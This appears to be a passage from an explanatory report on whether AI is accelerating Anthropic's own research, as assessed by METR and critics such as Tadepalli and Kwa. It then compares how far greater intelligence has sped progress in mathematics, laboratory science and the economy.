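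There could have been both a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter had Claude redraw METR's graph with both. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to affect the company's research. Each score is very uncertain, and dprkay grants that the whole pattern might be noise. The pace still probably increased, but by less than 1.9 times if part of the rise was a jump.

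The index covers only tasks with clear answers, and the newest models already score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks. METR also had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, isn't the cause. Steady growth in training compute can explain a steady rise in the index, but a faster rise would require compute to grow faster than before. METR saw Anthropic's figures and concluded that this hadn't happened, but outsiders can't check the figures. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train is consistent with METR's conclusion.

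METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is even harder to check because Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the public version, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't see the full version either. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role.

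Some staff had other explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed the name of that factor.

Mythos can't have caused the acceleration in late 2025, because Anthropic's staff seem to have begun using it only in early 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to that acceleration. The 80% figure applies to the pace in October 2026, by which time the staff had used several stronger models.

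An earlier disagreement shows that small differences in the estimated speed-up can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

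### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

METR's conclusion about training compute leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that these chips deserve much of the credit METR gives to AI. His calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

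labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Suppose AI makes every researcher K times as productive. With the same chips, progress would be K^0.55 times as fast. But the researchers now have more ideas ready to test, so an extra chip is more useful than it was. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it should keep adding them until experiment compute has also grown K-fold. Progress is then

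K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

If K is 2, better labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, the extra chips multiply that by 1.37, and together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour. Applying this to METR's estimate gives AI

0.8 × 0.55 = 44%

of the acceleration. Experiment compute gets 36%, and the remaining 20% has some other cause.

The result depends on the exponents. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up two-thirds of research spending, which would imply a labour exponent of about a third and lower AI's share to 27%.

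Several assumptions would instead raise AI's share of the joint effect, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. One is that extra chips, which Anthropic has to buy or take from training and customers, get more expensive. If the cost of adding more rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, the company adds fewer chips and AI's share is 80%. But if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

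A second possibility is that Anthropic was slow to move chips into research. AI would account for 80% of the joint effect if, after a full year, the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because he expects leading companies to review every month how they divide their compute. A third possibility is that labour matters far more than the formula implies, with exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute. He thinks this is unlikely because Epoch AI estimates that less is spent on staff than on research compute.

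None of these quite restores METR's figure of 80%. If a fifth of the acceleration came from elsewhere, 80% of the joint effect is only 64% of the total, and a labour exponent of 0.9 raises this to 72%. Getting back to 80% requires crediting AI with the whole joint effect, which would be right if experiment compute hadn't expanded in response to AI at all.

METR's figure would also be right if METR counts the extra chips as a result of AI, since Anthropic had little reason to add them until AI made them useful. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done this. METR's figure would then measure how much of the acceleration would disappear without AI, while Tadepalli's would measure how much AI would have achieved without the extra chips.

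Anthropic has been adding chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, and fast growth alone isn't enough for Tadepalli's argument, which requires experiment compute to have grown faster after AI began to help than before.

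The interviews give his argument some support. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another described trying many more experiments at once. A third said the work was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If the compute bottleneck objection is right, we would expect this once AI has made coding easy. Yet METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute in the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to add more.

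The disagreement has practical consequences because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, applies when progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, provided that the cause is plausibly AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. In early November 2026, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. If shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, METR's estimate implies that AI contributes a factor of 1.74 to a doubling of the rate of progress, and Tadepalli's implies a factor of 1.36.

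### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of a company's progress takes roughly ten times as much labour if everything else stays the same. A model's capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if compute does not grow faster, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra goes above that range because the researchers have been using up the easy ideas faster.

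But if Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its labour, no squaring is needed, and an increase of two to three times would be enough at the start, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The answer therefore depends heavily on experiment compute, for which the figures are unpublished. Depending on those figures, AI could be making each researcher somewhat more productive, or it could be letting each one do ten days' work in a day.

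Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

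The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and it measures the share of work that AI led rather than how much AI sped the work up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if AI leads mostly the easy parts. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

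The figures on compute allocation would be more useful for testing Tadepalli's argument if they also covered the period before October 2025, because a snapshot can't show a change in growth. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the investigation before METR reached a conclusion. Even that check might not have shown how much compute went to experiments.

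### From lines of code to research

Code is much easier to count than research. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implied about research. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the note.

His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If code output rises by a factor of M, research output rises by

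M^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other research work. Surprisingly, this made little difference to research output. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers shift their time towards other work as coding gets faster. To produce eight times the code, they would need AI to make coding 23 times as fast, and research output would rise 2.75-fold. If the elasticity is 2, researchers spend most of their time coding, so AI would need to make coding only 4.8 times as fast, and research output would rise 2.9-fold.

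The estimated 2.8-fold research gain is about a third of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, and it assumes that each new line is as valuable as an old one. Kwa doubts that assumption because AI may speed up low-stakes code much more than the code on which an important experiment depends. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middling figure of 1.83 to correct for this would leave a 4.4-fold increase in code and a research gain of about 1.8 to 2.1.

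Some of the new code is useful but not very important. Kwa gives the example of redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check, which nobody would have bothered doing by hand. People may also write more code than is good for their research because doing it with AI is fun. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the true increase in code could be closer to 2.5 times, and the simple model would then give a gain of about 1.6. Kwa's own best estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5 times.

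As AI writes more code, the total amount of code is likely to become a less informative measure of how much the work has sped up. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's result hardly depends on the elasticity when M is 8, but this is a mathematical coincidence that disappears when M is 45. The model then gives a research gain of about 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 with an elasticity of 1, and 12 with an elasticity of 2. Choosing among these would require knowing how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time.

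Overall progress also speeds up less than labour does. With Greenblatt's exponents and a fixed number of chips, a company whose researchers work 2.8 times as fast progresses about 1.8 times as fast. To progress twice as fast, it would need them to work 3.5 times as fast.

### What people say about their own productivity

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, so AI companies can't reliably measure this just by asking their researchers. In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, assigned at random. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown result is out of date, but researchers could still misjudge their own speed.

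The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain should mean the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. A researcher who answers "four times" may instead be thinking of a task that used to take four hours and now takes one.

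METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to try to separate these meanings. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which raises speed much more than value if the project hardly needs a dashboard.

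Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is also far from random.

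Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, reported a twofold gain in March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain in March 2027. The increase would still be informative if people exaggerated every figure by the same proportion, but all three figures come from one survey, so the trend depends on memory and guesswork.

| Estimate | Whom it covers | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
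| Kwa's code model | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times (median) |
| Cotra's inference from the index | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | About 10 times |
| Polls on Anthropic's Slack | Anthropic, October 2026 | Up to 12 times |

These estimates cover different people, months and definitions of productivity, so some of the spread is real. Cotra notes that the figure of ten fits the Slack polls surprisingly well, but the polls are weak support. METR gave them little weight because staff had barely thought about their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR now recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased about the gains.

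A randomised trial would be better, but good trials have become hard to run. METR ran another in late 2025. According to Kwa, AI has since become so useful that METR can't run a proper trial, because developers prefer to work with AI. If developers hold back the tasks on which they most want AI, the remaining tasks make it look less useful than it is. The tasks that take longest without AI also cost the most to include, since somebody has to pay for the extra hours.

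### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

METR can compare Anthropic only with its own past, because no identical company did the same research without AI. Anthropic's staff, chips, data and research ideas changed along with its models, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate. Other developers don't make a good control group because they use AI too. The slower acceleration across all developers might mean that their AI helps them less, or only that Anthropic started from a slower pace.

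METR's evidence is therefore fairly good on whether the pace increased but much weaker on why. The 80% estimate is a judgement by people who saw far more than they could publish, so it deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But even they found several plausible interpretations of the most informative evidence. Anthropic could narrow these down by giving each new model to half of its research teams a month before the others. If the first half sped up at once and the second half a month later, hiring and general growth in compute would be poor explanations. The comparison would probably understate AI's effect, because some of the benefit would spread between teams.

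Even a reliable figure for AI's share wouldn't show how much of it came from greater intelligence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. So far, though, the researchers mostly describe AI writing code and letting them test more ideas at once, which is closer to having many competent assistants than one brilliant colleague. The models had to become capable enough to write the code, and after that a company could use as many as it could afford. If future models also become good at supplying ideas, Anthropic's researchers will probably stop naming ideas as a bottleneck and name only compute.

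## Where thinking alone has been enough: mathematics, laboratory science and the economy

A mathematician can often settle a question with thought, a library and a modest computer, while a doctor who wants to know whether a drug works has to wait for patients to get better or worse. If intelligence is the critical factor in progress, better AI should transform mathematics quickly, and its effect on other fields should depend on what they need besides intelligence. By the end of 2026 there was enough evidence to start comparing fields.

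### What a little more intelligence is worth

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra progress on a task when whoever is doing it becomes slightly smarter and nothing else changes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adapts the term from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force with no planes left gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a laboratory waiting for its mice to age may gain little from a smarter biologist.

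In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, mocked the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism". He quoted a Singularity Institute scenario in which a new superhuman AI cracks protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later, it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building nanotechnology. Kelly objected that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading everything written about them, because most of the necessary data doesn't exist yet and experiments on living things take "calendar time". He wrote that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

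Kelly is right about calendar time, but he underestimates how much people can discover in old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915 without new observations. Protein folding is a mixed case. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had taken decades to work out by experiment.

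Amodei thinks intelligence is very powerful but "isn't magic fairy dust", and lists five things that limit it. Processes in the outside world take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex to predict. Human laws and habits also limit what intelligence can do, as do physical constraints such as the speed of light.

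When a problem is complex enough, even a very large increase in ability may help little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days, and a smarter forecaster with the same instruments would gain less than that.

Amodei expects many of the limits other than intelligence to loosen over time. An AI can't make a mouse age faster, but it might find a way to get the same answer from cells in a dish. The return to intelligence can therefore be low over a month and high over a decade.

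The neuroscientist Konrad Kording is more doubtful. In *Intelligence saturation*, he points out that an infinitely clever baseball player would still miss some balls, because arms move only so fast. Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu have built a model in which the economy needs both intelligence and physical inputs, using the same kind of formula that appears in the debate about compute bottlenecks. For example, with equal weights, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and fixed physical inputs, 1% more intelligence at first raises output by 0.5%. After intelligence has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and after it has grown a hundredfold, 0.01%. Output never reaches double its starting level.

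That ceiling stays fixed only if the physical inputs do. One of Kording's readers suggested that the main limit on robots may be the software that controls them. If so, smarter AI would also increase the supply of physical work, and the ceiling would rise. This would apply to only some of Kording's examples. Better software might let a robot assemble cars, but it wouldn't make patients in a clinical trial respond any sooner.

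### Mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the help of internal Claude models.

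The number of mentions measures a problem's fame rather than its difficulty or importance, but fame is quite useful for judging the role of intelligence. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades, so AI is unlikely to have solved them only because nobody else had tried. The mathematicians also had access to the same published mathematics as the AI.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI was simply trying huge numbers of cases until one disproved a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the previous decade. Finding a counterexample may also take some thought. The mathematician Terence Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

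The largest set of results came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

Most of these results took surprisingly little computing. The average was about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That is too little computing for the swarms of 10,000 agents behind some earlier results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000. The upper figure is about a month's pay for an American mathematics professor.

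For most of these problems, the quality of the thinking seems to have mattered more than the number of minds working on each one. Having many minds still helped, because no single mathematician could have attempted 4,000 problems in so many areas. The model made no reported progress on nine-tenths of the 4,000, and nobody knows how many of those need a smarter model and how many only need more than three hours.

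Mathematics has its own bottleneck in checking proofs. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and it was hard to be sure of every step. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by rewriting a proof in steps so small that a computer can verify each one, but doing this by hand is extremely tedious.

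According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, AI became good at translating proofs into a form that a computer can check in the summer of 2026. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November they could do it in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. The same month, a computer check confirmed Helfgott's result. AI had greatly eased a shortage of expert time that might otherwise have delayed its own proofs.

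### The search for high-rank curves

The AI results in mathematics still depend on human work, and the search for unusual elliptic curves is a good example. An elliptic curve has an equation such as

y² = x³ + Ax + B.

Mathematicians study the points on the curve where x and y are both fractions. On some curves, one such point is enough to find all the others by drawing lines through known points and seeing where they cross the curve again. Other curves need several independent starting points, and the number they need is called the rank. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

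Mathematicians took 18 years to raise the record from rank 28 to rank 29, which they reached in 2024. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that in 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. They gave it a relatively simple prompt, though both already knew the subject well. In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on social media. Andrej Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent points on the curve, so anyone with suitable software can check the claim.

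Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that these AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The record rose by one over nearly two decades after that, then by three within months, so AI probably made a large difference, but it was using a very good human idea. Nobody repeated the search with the same computers and no AI, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from AI and how much from computing power.

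Putting a theorem to use also takes much more than proving it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. One result is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but he doesn't expect anyone to put it into practice soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful if mathematicians came to understand them. Understanding them would take more thinking, by people or by AI, and somebody would then have to build something that uses them.

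### Laboratory science

People can work on some problems in biology without a laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The search took about 20,000 hours of agent time, equivalent to ten years of full-time work for one person.

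But as of early October, nobody knew what the system does. A DNA sequence can suggest a protein's function if it resembles one biologists already understand, but somebody has to make the protein and test it to check.

Scientists also disputed how much of the discovery was Claude's. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as saying the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

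The agents supplied the labour. Whether they also supplied the research taste depends on whether people told them where to look. Either way, they relied on databases that laboratories had spent decades filling.

Biologists discovered the original CRISPR system in a similar way. Japanese researchers noticed an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA in 1987. In the early 2000s, the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared the sequences between the repeats with DNA databases and found that some matched viruses. He inferred that they were part of an immune system. In 2007, researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed this with experiments on yogurt bacteria. In 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that scientists could direct one of the system's enzymes to cut a DNA sequence of their choice.

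Amodei uses this history as evidence that smarter scientists would have made faster progress, since it took 25 years for anyone to see that the system could edit genes. Some of the delay seems avoidable. Mojica, for instance, spent more than a year trying to get a journal to publish his idea. But he couldn't have found matching viruses before the databases contained them, and even smarter scientists would still have needed to do the later experiments.

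Amodei estimates that biology sees about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that these discoveries lead to more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which he takes as a sign of skill, though it could also be because successful scientists get more money and better laboratories. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because too many experiments have to be done in sequence.

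Thinking can already take up a tiny part of the time needed to develop a medicine. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those eleven months by two days.

However, a better drug can shorten its own trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, researchers need roughly

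16 / d²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. If d is 0.2, they need 400 patients in each group. If d is 0.8, they need only 25. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that AI could help by designing drugs with larger effects.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A good enough simulation of the human body might reduce this number, but researchers would first need data from real patients to show it was accurate.

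### The economy

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small partly because companies spend most of the money on imports. The combined gain from the construction and the accompanying stock market boom is about 0.6%.

These gains come from spending on AI and from the wealth it has created for shareholders, so they would appear even if the models did nothing useful. Productivity is a better measure of what the models contribute. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large", even though AI was solving famous mathematical problems at the time.

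In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a model might assess an insurance claim in seconds, but the insurer still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, connect the model to its old databases and persuade regulators that customers are treated fairly.

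Electricity is the usual precedent. The economist Paul David wrote in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor. This supports the view that organisations determine how quickly the gains arrive. It also means that small early gains are weak evidence of how large the eventual gains will be. We can't tell from Furman's estimates whether the return to intelligence in the economy is low or only delayed.

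AI might also need less time than electricity did. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could plan the reorganisation itself and write the software that connects it to the old systems. People could also use AI to start new companies, which have no old routines to change. Competition would then push existing companies to catch up.

A lack of permission seems harder for AI to get around. AI could write a better application to a regulator, but the regulator would still have to approve it. Customers may insist on a human doctor or teacher for reasons unrelated to competence. Kording gives the example of remote schooling during the pandemic, which led to significantly worse results even though the lessons were easy to deliver online.

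In Kording and Marinescu's model, people move into physical jobs as AI takes over intellectual work. Wages may rise at first, because cheap intelligence makes physical work more productive, and then fall as more workers compete for those jobs. The share of workers in physical jobs is therefore a sign of whether thinking is becoming abundant while other inputs stay scarce.

### Low returns or weaker AI?

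AI may have achieved less in biology and business than in mathematics because it is not yet as intelligent in those fields, rather than because intelligence matters less there. AI learns best where its answers are easy to check, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the return to intelligence is low outside mathematics, even much better models will change other fields slowly. If the models are still weak in those fields, progress could speed up as soon as their mathematical abilities transfer.

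Evidence from people suggests that the importance of intelligence varies by field. High test scores strongly predicted which Finnish men became inventors. Inventors usually have to build and test things, so intelligence seems to matter a good deal in practical research. It may matter less in management, since the chief executives of large Swedish companies had less exceptional scores.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving different AI models to laboratories with similar equipment and budgets, then counting the findings each laboratory confirmed per experiment. If laboratories with better models confirmed many more findings per experiment, the return to intelligence would be high even where experiments are slow.

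In mathematics, better thinking has so far been enough to solve problems that had stumped people for decades, with hardly any new equipment beyond computers. This is strong evidence that intelligence was the scarcest input in mathematics. Intelligence is also necessary in medicine and most of the economy, but a lack of time, data or permission often limits progress first.

AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine because its experiments run on computers. It can still be limited by a shortage of chips. Better AI could therefore speed up AI research for years before it makes much difference to patients.
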